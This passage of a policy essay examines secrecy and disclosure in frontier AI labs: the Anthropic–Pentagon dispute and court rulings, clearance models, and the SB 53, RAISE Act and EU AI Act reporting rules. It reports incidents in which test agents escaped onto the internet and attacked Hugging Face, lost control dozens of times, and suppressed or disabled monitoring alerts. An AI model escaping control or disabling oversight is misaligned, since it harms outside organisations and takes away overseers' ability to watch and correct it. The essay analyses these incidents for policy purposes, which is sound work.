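The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk a few months earlier. In fall 2025 the Pentagon had asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. When the deadline came, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with the company.

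Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. The California court ruled for the company on August 27, finding that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. Officials had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. The court also noted that the government was still discussing sensitive uses of Mythos with Anthropic while claiming to fear that the company would sabotage its products.

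On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington then upheld the Pentagon's action under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the court, treated it as the secretary's job to weigh the risks of new technology. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

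On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction. Unless the full court intervenes, the September ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from military contracts.

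Anthropic apparently kept its security clearances at first. Its March 2026 court filing, as quoted by longform.social, said its staff's clearances "remain in place today". The clearances don't necessarily conflict with the supply-chain label, because a clearance concerns whether a company can keep the government's secrets, while the label concerns whether its product could be used for sabotage or spying. But DCSA had cleared Anthropic when the disputed restrictions were already in force, which makes it harder to believe that those restrictions suddenly made the company a threat.

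A facility clearance doesn't entitle a company to any work, so a lab that relied on classified contracts for much of its income would have found it harder than Anthropic did to refuse Hegseth's demand.

### Applying the rules to a whole lab

A hypothetical lab in San Francisco has 5,000 employees, several offices abroad, and publicly traded shares. A foreign government's investment fund owns 6 percent of it, and hundreds of millions of people use its chatbot. One classified contract could be enough to get the lab a sponsor and a clearance, but the contract would cover only the work the agency needed.

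The foreign fund would be manageable. If it had no right to a board seat, a board resolution might be enough. The company would have to report share sales only if they affected control. Foreign customers could cause more trouble than foreign shareholders, because a popular chatbot earns money in many countries and DCSA could treat heavy dependence on that income as a source of foreign influence.

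The founders might be harder to accommodate. If the chief executive were not a US citizen, the company could try to put a cleared American in charge of the facility and exclude the chief executive from classified information. That could work if classified contracts were a side business, but it would make little sense if all the lab's research were classified, because the chief executive could no longer learn how the company's main product worked.

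Staff would be the biggest obstacle. The lab's foreign offices couldn't get US facility clearances, and neither could Google DeepMind's London headquarters, which would have to depend on British rules. In San Francisco, the lab might need special badges, escorts and separate work areas to keep foreign employees away from controlled work. Contractors can manage this when a few foreign engineers work near a secret project. But most top AI researchers in the United States got their first degrees abroad, so at a lab the same barriers could divide nearly every research team.

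The insider-threat rules would fit more easily, since frontier labs already monitor staff and hire former intelligence officers to do it. The main change would be that labs would have to report employees to the government. A researcher who now tells a lab's security team about a debt or a foreign relationship might say less if the information could end up in a government file.

DCSA could inspect the whole lab if classified information were kept throughout it, but only to check whether the company protects that information. Its inspectors don't judge whether a model is safe to release, so the arrangement wouldn't give the public an independent safety regulator.

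A public chatbot hardly fits the cleared-contractor model. If the weights were classified, the lab would need the government's approval before using them to serve the public. Contractors may not declassify anything on their own, even after the declassification date printed on a document has passed. A lab that releases a new model every few months would have to wait for an agency's decision each time.

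### A cleared unit, a cleared lab or a government-owned lab

The easiest design is a cleared unit separate from the commercial company. DCSA considers a parent and its subsidiary separately, so a lab could put its classified work in a subsidiary and exclude the parent from the secrets. A branch office wouldn't allow this, because the home office needs a clearance at least as high as that of any branch. Google and OpenAI signed their 2025 Pentagon agreements through public-sector subsidiaries. According to the court's order, Anthropic itself received the clearance, so it either chose a different structure or had one imposed on it.

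A separate unit protects what the government tells the lab, but not the lab's main models. If 200 of the imaginary lab's employees worked in the unit, the other 4,800 would include almost everyone who trained those models. A foreign spy who wanted the weights could target the commercial side instead.

In a fully cleared lab, the government's rules would cover the weights and the research as well. The government could do this by paying for the research, so that the lab produced it on the government's behalf, or Congress could pass a secrecy law for AI. The lab would lose much of its control over hiring, publishing and product releases. In return, it would gain some formal rights that it lacks when an agency makes an informal request. A contractor can challenge a classification, and the government may not punish it for doing so. If the agency hasn't answered within 120 days, which is a long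 wait in a field that moves as fast as AI, the contractor can go to the interagency appeals panel.

The nuclear weapons laboratories are a third possible model. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, and pays contractors to run them. The University of California managed Los Alamos from 1943 to 2006, and a Honeywell subsidiary now runs Sandia. The staff work for the contractor, but the Energy Department sets the mission and the security rules.

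The Los Alamos design solves the problem of ownership, because the government commissions the research from the start. But Los Alamos began as a government project, with no consumer product or shareholders. Turning a private lab into something similar would mean buying it or taking it, and the Constitution requires fair payment if the government takes it. Building a new government lab would avoid that, but it would have to compete with private labs for researchers and computing power, and the existing labs would still have their own secrets to protect.

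| Question | Cleared unit | Fully cleared lab | Government-owned lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the main models? | The company | The company or the government, depending on the contract or law | The government |
| Who needs a clearance? | Staff on classified work and key managers | Nearly all researchers | Nearly all researchers on the main models |
| Do government rules protect the main weights? | No | Yes | Yes |
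| Can the public use the main models? | Yes | Only with government approval | Only with government approval |
| What would it take? | A sponsor and a classified contract | Government funding for all the research, or a new law | Money from Congress to build or buy a lab |

The designs can also be combined. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would run one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, so government scientists could use the model for secret work while OpenAI kept selling access to its own copy. The government could also pay a cleared team inside a lab to study a single dangerous subject, such as attacks on encryption, without restricting the rest of the company's research.

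A cleared unit is the most practical choice if officials mainly want to use AI on classified information. It does little for officials who fear that China will steal the models. To prevent theft, the government could require better security directly, without adopting contractor rules that also restrict who may own a company and what it may publish.

### Where labs already resemble contractors

Labs resemble defence contractors when they work for the government. Anthropic has gone through the same vetting as an arms manufacturer, its cleared staff handle classified work, and its engineers have reportedly worked inside an intelligence agency. OpenAI and Google supply models for classified networks under agreements that are only partly public. In this work, the government already decides what is secret and who may see it.

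The labs are less like cleared contractors in their internal security, which uses similar methods but is usually overseen by the company, and there is almost no resemblance in how they develop their models. They choose their own researchers, raise money from foreign investors, sell to the public and own the weights. Even with its Top Secret clearance, Anthropic could publish the weights of a commercial model without breaking the contractor rules on classified information. DCSA might then decide that the company posed an unacceptable risk to national security and revoke the clearance. Anthropic would lose its classified work but could still publish.

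## Do transparency laws push the other way?

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier labs to publish information about catastrophic risks and report serious accidents to officials. These laws reduce secrecy about dangers more than secrecy about methods. They also create confidential files, because officials must keep the most sensitive reports from the public.

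### What the three laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. She signed a negotiated rewrite on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewrite follows much of California's text and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

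Coverage under both state laws depends on computing power and revenue. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A startup that trained such a model before reaching that revenue would therefore be exempt from most of the duties.

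A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces the risk and how it protects unreleased model weights. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. It counts only certain causes, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or that escapes its developer's control. If the developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

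When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can meet this requirement. A limited release counts too, unless the recipients mainly develop or evaluate the model. A lab that gave a model to 50 companies to find flaws in their own software would therefore probably have to publish a report, but a lab that used the model only internally would not.

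Neither state requires a lab to publish its model's architecture, training methods or computing power. The Transparency Index found that labs were especially secretive about these subjects.

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires more technical disclosure. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, must publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also document details such as a model's size, training methods and computing power, and give these documents to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Some exceptions apply to open-source models. EU officials can therefore learn facts that a lab hides from everyone else outside the company.

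The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Act has no revenue test.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model. They have to publish summaries of these documents only where the public needs them to assess or reduce systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though it must still obey the act.

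| Question | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties? | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations on the EU market |
| What must they publish? | A framework, and risk summaries with each release | The same | A training-content summary and, under the code, some risk summaries |
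| What goes only to officials? | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus a statement that names major owners | Full frameworks, model reports, incident reports and technical documents |
| When must they report an incident? | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
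| When did the duties begin? | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines possible a year later |

Both states also require labs to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The EU gives companies until August 2027 to make older models comply with the AI Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but the proposal did not change the deadlines for general-purpose models.

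For a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California.

### What officials learn and the public doesn't

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York's version, in *S. 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), lets a company propose a different schedule, but the state must agree to it.

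These reports give officials some information about internal deployment, which labs otherwise publish little about. California must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know", the same principle that governs classified information. Both states also exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws, so journalists cannot obtain them by request.

The public gets anonymized totals instead. California must produce annual incident reports starting January 1, 2027, and New York must do so starting January 1, 2028. Only a handful of companies are large enough for the laws' main duties to apply to them, so readers could easily guess which lab an unusual incident involved. Officials may leave out details to prevent this.

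California officials can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, so a report that the public can't see might reach the NSA.

SB 53 also limits the labs' power to keep their own staff quiet. A lab may not punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. This protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and some people inside the company, but not to the press. It applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

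In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticized late amendments for narrowing who qualified for protection. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### What a lab may black out

California and New York let a company redact the documents they require it to publish. The redaction must be necessary to protect trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

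Suppose a framework gives the exact speed limit on data leaving a lab's servers. The lab could remove the number and explain that publishing it would help a thief plan around the limit. If the lab instead blacked out the whole section and wrote "confidential", readers wouldn't know what kind of information was missing or why.

Unlike the classification rules, SB 53 allows secrecy for commercial reasons. A lab also doesn't need approval to redact, and the law creates no panel to hear challenges. The attorney general can sue if a redaction goes too far, but would first have to suspect that it did.

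California doesn't require labs to send officials an unredacted copy of the framework. Under the EU code, the AI Office gets the full text unless a national security law prevents it, and companies can remove sensitive material from the public summaries. European officials can therefore routinely check what companies withhold from the public, while California officials would usually have to investigate to see it.

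Anthropic's August 2026 risk report blacked out caveats about six unnamed security controls. Anthropic has a reasonable security case for withholding the list, because naming the controls would point attackers to possible weaknesses. But outsiders can't tell whether the caveats are minor or serious. SB 53's redaction rule applies to the report only if Anthropic published it to comply with the law.

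xAI sued over California's separate law on training data, arguing that the state was taking its property without compensation by forcing it to reveal trade secrets. The law requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used, though the Institute for Law & AI notes that it doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be. In March 2026 a court refused to block enforcement while the case continued, because xAI had relied on generalizations and hypothetical examples, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). SB 53 would be harder to attack on this ground because it allows companies to redact their trade secrets.

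### An escaped model under each law

OpenAI's July 2026 accident shows how little a serious incident may trigger under transparency laws. During testing, agents running on unreleased models escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. They got into five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

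SB 53 requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", which must fit one of four descriptions:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm.
- A lab loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

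The Hugging Face attack caused no reported deaths or injuries. The last description of a reportable incident might have applied, since the agents had bypassed OpenAI's controls, but it requires both deception and a greater risk of catastrophe. California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The public learned about the attack because OpenAI chose to announce it.

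New York's law was not yet in force. Even if it had been, its shorter deadline wouldn't have applied, because the law uses the same four descriptions.

The EU code is broader. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model, including a cyberattack or the theft of its weights. But the AI Act generally exempts testing done before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report this attack. Any report would have gone to the AI Office in confidence.

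In a worse version of this accident, the escaped model disables a hospital's computers and a patient dies. Suppose the lab discovers this on March 1, 2027, after the attack has ended.

| Law | Must the lab have reported the July 2026 attack? | Deadline if a patient dies | What the lab must tell the public right away |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, according to the state | March 16 | Nothing |
| RAISE Act | No, and it was not in force | March 4 | Nothing |
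| EU act and code | Unclear | March 11, if they cover the model | Nothing |

News of the death would probably come from the hospital or the police, but these laws wouldn't require the lab to say publicly that its model was responsible. California and New York would include the incident in anonymized reports around January 2028. If the lab later released the model, it would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment, which might not mention the death. Staying silent wouldn't violate the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a false denial could.

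The definition also leaves out the event that worries security officials most, a foreign spy stealing the weights of a lab's best model. Neither state law would require a report of such a theft unless someone was hurt.

After the hack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants developers to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, even if nobody was hurt.

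### Frameworks and compliance in 2026

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated it when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and OpenAI denied the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

Such disputes are hard to settle when a framework is vague. When Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks, Anthropic's got the highest overall score, 34 percent. The median was 18 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8 percent. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

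Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most offered almost nothing on finding dangers that nobody had predicted, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audits. For major decisions, including whether to stop developing a model, many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate," which commit a lab to very little.

The scores come from before SB 53 took effect, so they can't show whether the law has improved the frameworks. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, which suggests a need for the law's requirement that large developers publish a justification for any material change to their frameworks. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026 because of the Hugging Face attack, so the new version should come with a justification.

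Anthropic published an updated Responsible Scaling Policy and two risk reports in 2026. These documents revealed weaknesses that a purely promotional report would leave out, such as employees carelessly approving AI commands. They are evidence that a lab can publish useful criticism of itself, but Anthropic had published safety policies before any law required them.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

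On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Xinhua's coverage and Smalley's article *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) also describe only those two grounds.

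SB 53 could still matter to the case because the unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies. Those allegations resemble violations of SB 53, which forbids labs from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk and requires them to follow their frameworks.

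The older law's maximum penalty is much smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The state would need to prove 400 violations against one defendant to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53. But under the older law, the state can also ask the court to order changes at OpenAI and take away profits from the alleged violations, while SB 53 provides only for fines against companies.

The investigation has already revealed incidents that the reporting rules did not. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

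California alleges that OpenAI gave it limited information even under subpoena. The complaint says that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and instead sent public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since the attack, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major lab had identified. Boone (2026) adds in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the company has published technical and independent reports.

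According to the lawsuit, OpenAI also reported in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is closer than the Hugging Face attack to SB 53's description of a model that deceives its developer. But being able to disable monitoring doesn't mean an agent did so deceptively, and the law also requires evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

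### What a share offering reveals

Laws that protect investors can force a lab to disclose facts that AI safety laws don't cover. A company that sells shares to the American public must describe its material risks in a registration statement, and buyers can sue if that statement is misleading. Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 filing that people had applied for jobs there under false identities.

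The filing also described who controls the company. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company of theirs, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Outside investors who dislike Anthropic's policy on secrecy will therefore have little power to change it.

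The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 cybersecurity rule also applies once a company has public reporting duties. The company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The US attorney general can delay this if disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety. Theft of a leading model's weights would probably be material even if nobody was hurt, so investors might learn about a theft that SB 53 doesn't require the lab to report.

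Investor rules also have large gaps. Even an alarming near-accident may not be material if it doesn't threaten the company's finances. Companies can also redact sensitive terms from some contracts they file, though the commission's staff can demand the unredacted copy. OpenAI, which has not listed its shares, can keep much of this information private.

### Paper compliance and maps for attackers

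One objection to the laws is that companies can comply by publishing long, vague documents. Stelling and colleagues gave low scores, which supports this concern. SB 53 requires developers to describe their "approach" to ten subjects but sets no minimum level of safety for models. New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle the same subjects, which may be only slightly stricter.

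Even a vague document has some value, because a lab can be held to what it promises and fined for false statements. A New York bill would go further by requiring the state to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, according to the New York State Senate. Minimum standards would make it harder for labs to comply only on paper, but they would also give a regulator more say over how labs manage their risks.

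Security specialists may worry instead that the laws help attackers, because each framework must cover how the lab protects unreleased weights, which a foreign spy would want. But a general description doesn't help a thief much. For example, Anthropic has said publicly that two people must approve access to its weights, and a spy who knows this still needs both people. Revealing which controls have weaknesses would be more dangerous, but the redaction rule lets a lab withhold details like that.

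Confidential reports to officials may be more dangerous. Like METR, California's emergency office will hold secrets from several competing labs, which makes it an attractive target. The need-to-know rule helps, but the office is a civilian agency that mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires. Neither state law sets technical security standards for storing the reports.

The objection that companies choose their own redactions is harder to answer. A lab might call an embarrassing test result a trade secret, and readers wouldn't know. The lab has to keep the unredacted text, but that helps only if someone eventually reads it.

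### Audits with access to secrets

An auditor could read the unredacted text without making it public. *S. 10373* (2026), a New York State Senate bill introduced in May, would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would see unredacted documents and everything the lab had sent to the state. It would check whether the lab had followed its framework, whether its redactions were lawful and whether its public statements matched the evidence.

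The verifier would have to publish a summary within 60 days of finishing its report. State officials could read the full report on request, but the public records law would not apply to it. Until 2029 a lab could choose any verifier without a financial stake in the company, and after that it would need one accredited by the state. A lab could not make payment depend on the result, but it could hire a different verifier the following year, so a verifier who wanted repeat business would have a reason to be lenient.

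Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose a broader system in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They argue that transparency alone can't create justified trust, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Auditors would examine a whole company, including its internal models, security and decision-making. They might inspect model internals, training processes and records of how the company uses its computing power, and interview staff.

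The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At AAL-2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading labs, auditors would see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to conduct audits at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

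A lab could limit the risk of leaks by showing its most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. It could also have an AI system analyze documents too sensitive to share and give the auditors a summary. That would protect the documents better, but the auditors would have to trust the AI system.

Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit body to accredit and discipline auditors, modeled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate frontier models and could gain work from such a system. But banks, manufacturers and many other companies routinely show secrets to outside inspectors, so readers don't have to trust the proposal's advocates to accept the basic idea.

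Audit requirements have had mixed success in legislatures. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required audits, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. New York's lawmakers dropped audits from the final RAISE Act, and the May 2026 bill would bring them back.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government could weaken these laws through pre-emption, which means overriding state law with federal law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump tried to take control of AI regulation from the states with an executive order. The order cannot cancel state laws by itself, but it directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week after the order, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting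 AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026).

Tokmakov (2026) wrote in *The State AI Law War* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both lobbying hard for state laws, but for opposite kinds. He expects companies to keep facing different rules in different states.

Anthropic has also sought a federal law. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it, according to an October 2026 article in The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

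A single federal law could be simpler for labs and could cover national security better than state officials can. If it replaced the state rules but required the same published frameworks and risk summaries, the public would lose little. If labs instead answered only to a federal process like the current review of unreleased models, whose framework the White House has not published, the public would lose documents it can read today.

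SB 53 already allows federal requirements to replace some of its own. California may let labs follow a federal incident-reporting standard that is roughly as strict as the state's or stricter, even if those reports never go to the state. New York's version would require labs to send the state copies. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a lab's federal contract, so the federal government could exempt some of a lab's work from California's rules by contract, without passing a law.
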